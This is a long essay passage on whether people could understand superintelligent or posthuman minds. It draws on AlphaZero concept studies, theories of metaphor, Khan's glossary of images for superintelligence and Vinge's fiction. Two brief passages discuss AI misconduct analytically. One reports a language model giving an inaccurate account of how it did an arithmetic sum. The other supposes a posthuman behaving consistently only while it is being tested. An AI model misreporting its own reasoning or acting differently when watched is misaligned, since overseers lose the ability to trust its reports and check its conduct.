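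*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, even though the program had never seen a human game. This suggests that different minds facing the same problem will arrive at some of the same ideas. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another program, which plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute most to its strength. The deeper layers may contain ideas that people lack, or they may hold familiar ideas in a form that is harder to detect.

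### Questions people already knew how to ask

All these successes began with something humans had made. Riemann stated his hypothesis in human concepts, and Alpöge's proof had to end with the same statement. The proof connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, which human mathematicians had been studying since the nineteenth century. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was also a human conjecture, about a puzzle that a child can understand. These cases show that people can get help with answers that are too long or too surprising for them, but they don't test whether help would work with ideas that humans could never frame.

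AlphaZero comes closer to such a test because, although people invented chess, they did not supply the concepts that Schut and colleagues looked for. Their study is the best evidence about unfamiliar concepts, but it involved only four players, and the concepts were all about a game those players had spent their lives playing. A posthuman might have concepts about things that people have never noticed, and it would then have no puzzles to teach them with.

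### Explanations that only feel right

People who depend on a smarter teacher also need to know whether its explanations are true. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Most were fairly confident at first, but lowered their ratings after they had to explain step by step how the devices worked.

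An explanation can be correct and still not describe what the machine did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how a version of Claude added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. But when they asked the model how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. That explanation would help someone learn addition, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know when the model was likely to make a mistake.

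The learner can test an explanation by using it on new cases. Suppose a posthuman runs a dam and says it opened the gates because heavy rain was coming. If that was the reason, it should keep them closed when the forecast is dry, other things being equal. Schut and colleagues used the same principle when they tested the grandmasters on new puzzles instead of asking whether the lesson had made sense. However, they used AlphaZero's own moves as the answer key. This matters little in chess, because anyone who doubts a move can play the game out and see who wins. Where no one can check the answers independently, a learner may come to agree with the teacher without learning anything true.

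Testing also requires repeated cases, so it can't check the reasons for a one-time decision, such as whether to merge two species of mind. A posthuman that knew people were testing it could act consistently with its explanation until the tests were over. People could ask a second posthuman, preferably one that would gain from finding faults, to check the first one's explanation. That helps only if the two are not working together and people can follow the dispute.

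### Kurzweil and the enhanced reader

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to keep up by merging with their technology. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), defines the singularity by the speed of technological change, whereas Vinge defined it by the arrival of smarter minds. Kurzweil asked whether humans would reach a point where they could not think fast enough to keep up, and answered, "For unenhanced humans, clearly so." But he expected the merger to make people vastly smarter, so their ability to understand the new world would grow along with it.

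He calculated that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and worked a million times faster would make a century of progress in an hour. If so, an unenhanced mathematician who spent five weeks reading the short version of the Riemann proof would fall more than 80,000 years of progress behind. Nobody has to keep up with everything. Scientists today read only a tiny fraction of what others publish, choosing what matters to them. But an unenhanced person would increasingly need a machine's advice on what to choose.

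In the book's *Epilogue*, Kurzweil agreed that it is hard to see past the event horizon of the singularity. But he thought that people today, though unenhanced, could still reach some "meaningful insights" into what was coming, just as physicists have drawn conclusions about black holes without having been inside one.

Enhancement leaves the unknowability claim intact for present-day humans, because enhanced people would no longer have present-day minds. It could still allow someone alive today to understand the world after the singularity eventually, provided that they remain the same person after being enhanced. Vinge's example of the embryo and the child gives reason to doubt that they would after large changes. Small changes are less worrying, since few people think that learning to read makes them someone else.

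Enhanced people might also make good teachers. Suppose a woman has a modest enhancement and her brother has none. She remembers thinking as he does, so she may know which comparison will help him and where he will get stuck. A slightly more enhanced friend could teach her, and so on up to the posthumans. But each of them could pass on only what the next one down could learn. If understanding some idea requires a rebuilt brain, the teaching will fail somewhere along the chain, and her brother will have to accept the idea on trust.

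## Poetry and metaphor where there are no equations

A teacher who can't pass on an idea can still offer a comparison. The enhanced sister might tell her brother that merging with another mind is a little like singing in a choir. He may feel that he has learned something, but it is hard to say what he has learned or whether it is true.

Niels Bohr, who built the first successful quantum model of the atom, thought that physicists had a similar problem with atoms. Werner Heisenberg recalled Bohr telling him, on a walk in the hills above Göttingen in the summer of 1922, that "when it comes to atoms, language can be used only as in poetry". A poet, Bohr added, cares less about describing facts than about creating images and mental connections. Today in Science History's *Niels Bohr Quotes on Language* warns that these are not Bohr's exact words. Heisenberg published them from memory almost fifty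 years later.

Physicists did not yet have a full theory of the atom in 1922. According to the introduction to a Chinese translation of Heisenberg's account, *海森伯：我的真正科学生涯从那个下午开始* (2024), Heisenberg remarked that Bohr had guessed his results from experiments instead of calculating them. But others could test the guesses. Bohr expected the undiscovered element 72 to resemble zirconium, while some chemists expected a rare earth. About six months after the walk, two of Bohr's colleagues in Copenhagen found the element in zirconium ore.

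The equations followed in 1925 and 1926, and after that physicists could work out how far each image applied. They say, for example, that an electron "spins". If it were literally a tiny spinning ball, its surface would have to move faster than light. An electron also has to turn around twice, instead of once, to get back to the state it started in. Physicists kept the word anyway, because they can tell from the equations which consequences of spinning apply to an electron. Heisenberg wrote in *Physics and Philosophy* (1958) that people never know exactly how far an ordinary word will apply, but that a mathematical scheme can fix precisely how concepts are connected.

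Bohr also limited the use of poetic language. In a later passage quoted on nLab, an online wiki for mathematics and physics, he insisted that physicists report the results of their observations in "unambiguous language". They can report the position of a needle on a dial without imagery, though they may need an image to describe an atom.

People who describe a posthuman world have neither equations nor measurements. If someone says that posthuman minds will "merge", nobody can calculate whether the merged mind would have two sets of memories, or observe one to find out. Bohr's remark is therefore much less encouraging for them than it sounds.

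Not all physicists shared his respect for poets. Paul Dirac, another founder of quantum theory, complained that science makes difficult things simpler to understand, while poetry makes simple things incomprehensible. Macdonald (2023), a poet with a degree in applied mathematics, replied in *Physics and poetry revisited* by comparing poetry to a laboratory where language behaves in odd ways that it never does in plain prose. This is a good defence of poetry, but such a laboratory mainly reveals how language works. Whether it can also reveal something about posthumans depends on what a metaphor does.

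### Whether a metaphor can be true

Max Black argued in *Metaphor* (1955) that a metaphor reorganises how people see a thing. If someone calls a man a wolf, listeners think of what everybody believes about wolves, for example that they are fierce and always hungry. They notice whatever in the man fits those beliefs and overlook the rest. Black compared this to looking at the night sky through smoked glass with a few clear lines on it. Only the stars along the lines are visible, and they seem to form a pattern.

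A metaphor is useful in this way only if listeners already know something about its subject. They usually know something about the man, but nobody has observed a posthuman. On Black's view, a metaphor for posthumans can only rearrange what people already have, which includes their hopes, their fears and their knowledge of present-day AI. It may still be worth hearing, because it can help people notice something about today's AI. A manager who thinks of an AI system as a tool might hear someone compare it to a new employee, and realize that she has never asked what it does when nobody is checking.

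Richard Boyd thought some metaphors do more than this in science. In *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979), he described how scientists borrow a word for something they suspect exists but can't yet define. Psychologists said that people "store" and "retrieve" memories, as computers do with data, before anyone knew what in the brain stored them. Boyd held that such words can refer to something real from the start, and that later research shows what it is.

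This works only if scientists can experiment on the thing and correct how they use the word. Nobody can experiment on the posthumans of 2100. However, some words that people use for current AI systems may turn out to name parts of later minds. "Attention" used to mean only something that people and animals do, but in a language model it is an exactly defined calculation that determines how much each word affects the processing of the others. If superintelligences descend from these models, engineers may already have names for a few of their features, without knowing what the rest of those minds will be like.

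Donald Davidson, who had doubted that anyone could make sense of a wholly alien language, argued in *What Metaphors Mean* (1978) that a metaphor means only what its words literally mean. On this view, "That man is a wolf" is false. The sentence may lead a listener to notice something, as a joke or a bump on the head may, but it doesn't state what the listener notices.

If Davidson was right, people can learn a fact about posthumans from a metaphor only if it prompts a claim in plain words and the claim is true. One objection is that people argue about whether metaphors are accurate. Employees may dispute whether their company is really "a family", and they seem to be asking more than whether the phrase is inspiring. Davidson could answer that they are arguing about plain claims, such as whether the company would keep paying someone through a long illness. Even if his theory of meaning is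 wrong, looking for a true claim in plain words is a practical way to find out whether anybody has learned anything from a metaphor.

### Khan's hurricane

The critic Nora Khan's *Towards a Poetics of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the fullest case for inventing more metaphors. She argued that people need to prepare for a superintelligence that they can't yet describe directly or prove anything about. If they imagine it as a clever, nerdy human, they will expect the wrong things from it. Better images would help them prepare, so she called a suitable poetics "a form of existential risk mitigation".

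Khan followed the example of the poet Jackie Wang, who had visited a UFO museum in Roswell and was disappointed that the aliens had two legs, two eyes and a mouth. Wang wrote about an alien of her own that is both one and many, has the consciousness of a fungus, and dies every night and comes back to life in the morning. We shouldn't expect to meet such an alien, but comparing it with the museum's aliens makes it obvious how little the designers had changed the human form.

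Khan then offered a glossary of nine metaphors for superintelligence: hurricane, architect, sovereign, star system, front line, search party, agent, swarm and scaffolding. The hurricane came from Nick Bostrom, who had told a journalist that it is best to think of an AI as a force of nature, strong but indifferent. This usefully corrects the expectation that a superintelligence would be either kind or spiteful. But the metaphor is also misleading, because a superintelligence that had some reason to enter a house would look for a way around boarded-up windows, which a hurricane does not do.

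Khan's search party does look for other ways in. She hoped that none of her metaphors would be anthropomorphic, but a search party consists of people, and "architect", "sovereign" and "agent" are also human roles. It seems very hard to picture planning without picturing a planner rather like us.

Khan's glossary is more useful as a collection than any of its entries would be alone, because the entries conflict, and readers who see only one image may not realize there are others to choose from. A swarm has many minds, while a sovereign is usually one. A hurricane is unaware of people, but Khan's sovereign does notice them, and in her example it responds to a drought by giving the stored water to other living things.

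People imagine different superintelligences when they start from different books. *Re-Envisioning Superintelligence using Generative AI and Science Fiction* (2025) draws on novels such as *Solaris* and *Singularity Sky* to propose one that is playful and develops together with humanity. We can't tell from either set of images which is closer to the truth.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of metaphor affects what people decide. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had people read a short report about crime in an imaginary city. One version called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city, but both gave the same statistics. Readers of the "beast" version were more likely to propose tougher policing and less likely to propose social reforms than readers of the "virus" version. Gerard Steen and colleagues (2014)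 found no such effect in similar experiments, so the effect may be weak or unreliable.

If the effect is real, it supports Khan's view that metaphors matter, but it is also worrying, because the readers preferred different policies without having learned anything different about crime. A vivid image of superintelligence could change people's plans in the same way, and nobody has shown that the new plans would be better. Khan herself thought better poetic language was unlikely to save humanity from being crushed or sidelined, and compared it to carrying a flashlight in the dark.

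### A letter from a possible future self

In "Letter from Utopia" (2008), Bostrom tried to describe a good outcome from the inside, through a letter to a present-day human from the person that human might become. The future self admits at once that words made for human experience will not be enough, so he asks readers to remember the best moment of their lives and tells them that life in Utopia is better than that by more than they can conceive.

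This method makes sense when readers can't imagine an experience directly. A child who has only climbed the hill behind her house can understand that a mountain is higher without knowing what the air is like at the top. Similarly, the letter gives its readers a sense of the direction in which the experience differs from their own.

The letter might be wrong, though, to assume that the best posthuman experiences lie further along the line from human boredom to human joy. Posthumans might value something that is no more like joy than joy is like the taste of salt. The future self is also biased, since it will exist only if the reader helps to bring it about. Like L. A. Paul's vampires, it recommends a life that its audience cannot compare with their own.

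The letter also makes some plain claims. It calls for much longer lives, greater mental abilities and more well-being, and researchers can study whether each is possible even if they don't know how it would feel.

### Stories that nobody can write

Novelists face the same difficulty as the future self, and must deal with it throughout a whole novel. In the 1960s the young Vernor Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with raised intelligence, and wanted to follow it with one about a human. Ted Chiang recounts in *Ted Chiang on Superintelligence and Its Discontents* that Vinge sent such a story to John W. Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, who rejected it with a note telling him, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

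Authors write about people cleverer than themselves. They can spend a month on a reply that a character gives in a second, and decide in advance what the right answer is. Arthur Conan Doyle knew where a visitor had been before Sherlock Holmes looked at the mud on the visitor's boots. These tricks work well for a mind that is only faster or better informed than the author's, but they fail for ideas that the author cannot have. The author can then say that the character had a brilliant idea and show its results, but has to leave out the idea itself.

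Campbell was therefore probably right that a story can't show a superhuman's thoughts, but it can still show their results, much as a chess spectator can predict the winner but not the moves.

Vinge found several ways to keep writing. One, he told Blaschke in a 2003 interview, was to have an enormous disaster push civilization back to a lower level of technology. Another was to change the laws of nature. *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) divides the galaxy into Zones, and superhuman minds can exist only in the outermost one. Humans live further in, where a reader can follow what they do. Vinge told io9 that the Zones rest on an essentially magical assumption. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that the novel's successor, *A Deepness in the Sky*, takes place thousands of years after progress in computing has levelled off.

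In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge skipped the singularity. His characters spend it in suspended time, return to an Earth without people, and have to work out from what remains whether humanity died or turned into something else. The online *Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* lists other ways to handle the singularity, such as ending the story before it happens or having fairly ordinary characters watch it from outside, as Charles Stross did in *Accelerando* (2005).

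In the notes he added to *TECHNOLOGICAL SINGULARITY* in 2003, Vinge called all this a "bag of tricks" for denying superhuman machines or keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. Writers might need such tricks even if superhumans were predictable, because a novel, unlike a forecast, needs a character readers can understand and care about.

Chiang has tried to write the kind of story Campbell thought impossible. In the Los Angeles Review of Books interview *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, he said his stories mostly begin with philosophical questions, many of them not new. The narrator of "Understand" (1991) receives an experimental treatment for brain damage and becomes more and more intelligent. He designs a new language because English is too clumsy for his thoughts, but he has to tell the reader so in English. He says he sees patterns everywhere but rarely explains what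 they are. Finally, a second superhuman destroys him by speaking a single word.

This ending has a long history. Chiang's essay introduces a 2025 reissue of J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which critics generally consider the first novel about superhuman intelligence. Its hero, Victor Stott, dies before he does very much. Chiang pointed out that killing the superhuman became a common way to avoid depicting what one would do. An author can't as easily kill off a whole civilization of machines. He wrote that a singularity taken as a real possibility becomes "an end to human narratives altogether".

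One of Chiang's own stories is a good counterexample. "The Evolution of Human Science" (2000) is a mock scientific journal article set long after "metahumans" have left human researchers behind. The humans no longer make original discoveries. They translate metahuman publications, reverse-engineer metahuman devices, and argue about whether this is worth doing. The mathematicians now explaining the Riemann proof that Levent Alpöge found with Claude are doing something quite similar, though they still make discoveries of their own. Chiang never describes a metahuman thought. Fiction can evidently get part of such a world right if the author writes about the humans in it.

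### Bacteria and companies

Vinge also described superhumans directly in his 1996 essay *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, which is about minds that merge and divide. He noticed that people fear posthumans because they think of how humans treat animals. He thought bacteria and companies would be better comparisons.

Vinge called bacteria a library of four billion years of solutions because they swap genes, including genes from types that lost out long ago. For example, bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen had to leave the open surface of the Earth almost two billion years ago, but they survive in airless places and their genes are still available. Companies also compete mainly through knowledge, and what a failed company knew can be useful elsewhere. Unlike bacteria, companies come in every size and can grow or shrink.

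The table restates his comparison as plain claims.

| Claim about posthumans | Where it comes from | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| They copy memories and skills directly from one another | Bacteria | Copied parts don't work in a different mind, or minds refuse them for fear of sabotage |
| What a loser knew survives | Bacteria and companies | Winners erase it |
| The loser survives too | Companies | Winners keep the knowledge and shut down the rest |
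| Minds combine for hard problems and separate afterwards | Companies | Large minds stay large once they have formed |
| There are many powerful minds | Vinge assumes it | One mind gains control of all the others |
| Their world need not be cruel | Vinge's conclusion | Only a proof that every such world must be cruel |

The first five claims are worth having because they could turn out false. The last one is so cautious that it is hardly a prediction.

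Bacteria can swap genes because they all use nearly the same genetic code. Mary Hesse's test of an analogy requires a cause of this sort, so the analogy depends on whether posthuman minds would also share a code. The evidence from present AI systems is mixed. In *Model soups* (2022), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the numbers inside several models that had started as copies of a single model, and the averaged model was often more accurate than any of them. Averaging two models that started out differently usually produces nonsense. Posthumans from the same family might therefore exchange skills easily, while those from different families would need some kind of translation.

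Bacteria support the second claim but not the third. Sandrine Borgeaud and colleagues showed in *The type VI secretion system of Vibrio cholerae fosters horizontal gene transfer* (2015) that cholera bacteria can stab their neighbours with a poisoned spear and take up the DNA that spills out, so the loser's knowledge survives even though the loser dies. Vinge's reassurance that losers continue to take part must therefore rest on the example of companies. But when a company goes bankrupt, its employees can look for other jobs because they are people as well as parts of the company. A part of a posthuman mind might have no life outside it.

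A theory from economics bears on the fourth claim. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that a company does a job itself when that is cheaper than arranging for someone outside to do it, and that this determines how large the company grows. The same reasoning might apply to minds. A signal needs at least a fifteenth of a second to travel along the surface to the far side of the Earth, and in that time a processor that takes a billion steps a second would take about 67 million. A planet-wide mind would lose a great deal of time if its parts consulted one another constantly, so it would have a reason to let distant parts work separately. This agrees with Vinge's picture, but it doesn't show that a large mind would ever agree to break up.

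The comparison can't support the fifth claim. Bacteria and companies both exist in large numbers, so anyone who starts from them has already assumed that there will be many posthumans. Someone who started from an image of a single mind, such as Khan's sovereign, would have reached the opposite conclusion just as easily.

Michael Nielsen had compared people to bacteria, and Vinge agreed with him that nobody dominates bacteria. In the other argument, bacteria stood for posthumans. Neither use is a mistake, but the choice of image is a large part of each argument.

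### "The Will of God"

In his essay on bacteria and companies, Vinge also wrote that the posthuman era is in a sense beyond human knowing, since its main actors will be "as gods compared to us". Such a sentence invites people to end the discussion as if by appealing to the Will of God, a reaction Anders Sandberg warned about. Sandberg thought this also made people feel helpless, because they came to see the singularity as destiny.

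The comparison is a little unfair to believers, who have argued about the will of God for thousands of years. But Robin Hanson had encountered the attitude Sandberg described. He complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the posthuman world, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them in return. Vinge did not, but he replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came gradually, speculating would be "a matter of life and death".

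Religious language is tempting here for the reason Bohr gave when he spoke of atoms. In another conversation recorded by Heisenberg and reprinted in The Marginalian (2018), Bohr said that the language of religion is closer to poetry than to science. People who lack literal words for something vast often use religious ones. Vinge told Blaschke that he would rather the singularity not affect religion before it happened, because "Religious claims do not need new clothing." Yet he ended his most famous essay by approving of Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes when it has passed beyond human comprehension. Damien Broderick (2012) also used religious terms to describe a secular future, which he imagined as "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia but some secular mix of both" (the Parousia is the second coming of Christ).

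Critics have compared talk of the singularity to religion. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds". Chiang wrote that talk about it in the technology industry has become "eschatological", like a doctrine about the end of the world. He also traced the ladder of minds, with animals below humans and superintelligences above them, back to the Great Chain of Being, a much older scheme that ranked plants below animals and humans below angels. He suggested that people could imagine something above humans that was not supernatural only after the theory of evolution had led them to think of species as moving along the chain.

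A prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. Many religions have stories about floods, but people who live beside rivers still have good reason to buy insurance. However, an image can lead people to expect things that nobody has argued for. Someone who thinks of the singularity as a Last Judgement may assume that it will arrive in a single moment, that it will affect everybody at once, and that ordinary politics will no longer matter afterwards. Each of these is a separate claim. Max More, for instance, expected superintelligence to take years to change the world, and nothing about superintelligence rules that out.

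Vinge was unusually frank about this danger. He suspected he had taken up the subject partly because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need. When Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 1998 that the singularity was good and nearly inevitable, Vinge wanted to agree. But he noted that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, true or not.

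Another danger is that one image crowds out everything else. James O'Sullivan wrote in Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that superintelligence has "colonized our collective imagination". Images of technology can also help bring about what they depict. Khan mentioned William Gibson's cyberspace, which reality later came to resemble. That may be because Gibson foresaw where computing was going, but some of the people who built the internet had also read his novels.

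### What an image can ask

Michael Faraday knew very little mathematics. In the nineteenth century he looked at the curves that iron filings form around a magnet and imagined that lines of force filled the space between objects. Other physicists already had an exact formula in which magnets acted on each other directly at a distance. The astronomer George Airy could not see why anyone would prefer something as vague as Faraday's lines.

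But the lines raised a question that the formula did not: if something in the space between two magnets carries the force, does the force take time to cross? Faraday suggested that it might in a sealed note he left with the Royal Society in 1832. More than thirty years later, James Clerk Maxwell turned the lines into equations and calculated that electric and magnetic disturbances travel at the speed of light.

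Anyone who rejects images until there is a model to test them would have had to reject Faraday's. His example doesn't justify every image, because he had iron filings and could keep running experiments. An image of posthumans can't lead to a measurement of them, but it can lead to questions people can work on now, including some about what to do rather than what will happen.

Vinge's merging and dividing minds raise several of these. Suppose that a person who exists as software makes a hundred copies of herself the day before an election, and the copies merge again the day after. Election law was written for people who can't divide or merge, so it doesn't determine how many votes she should have. If two minds merge and one had committed a crime, it is also unclear whom a court should punish. Lawyers could start working on both problems without knowing what merging feels like, or whether anyone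 will ever do it.
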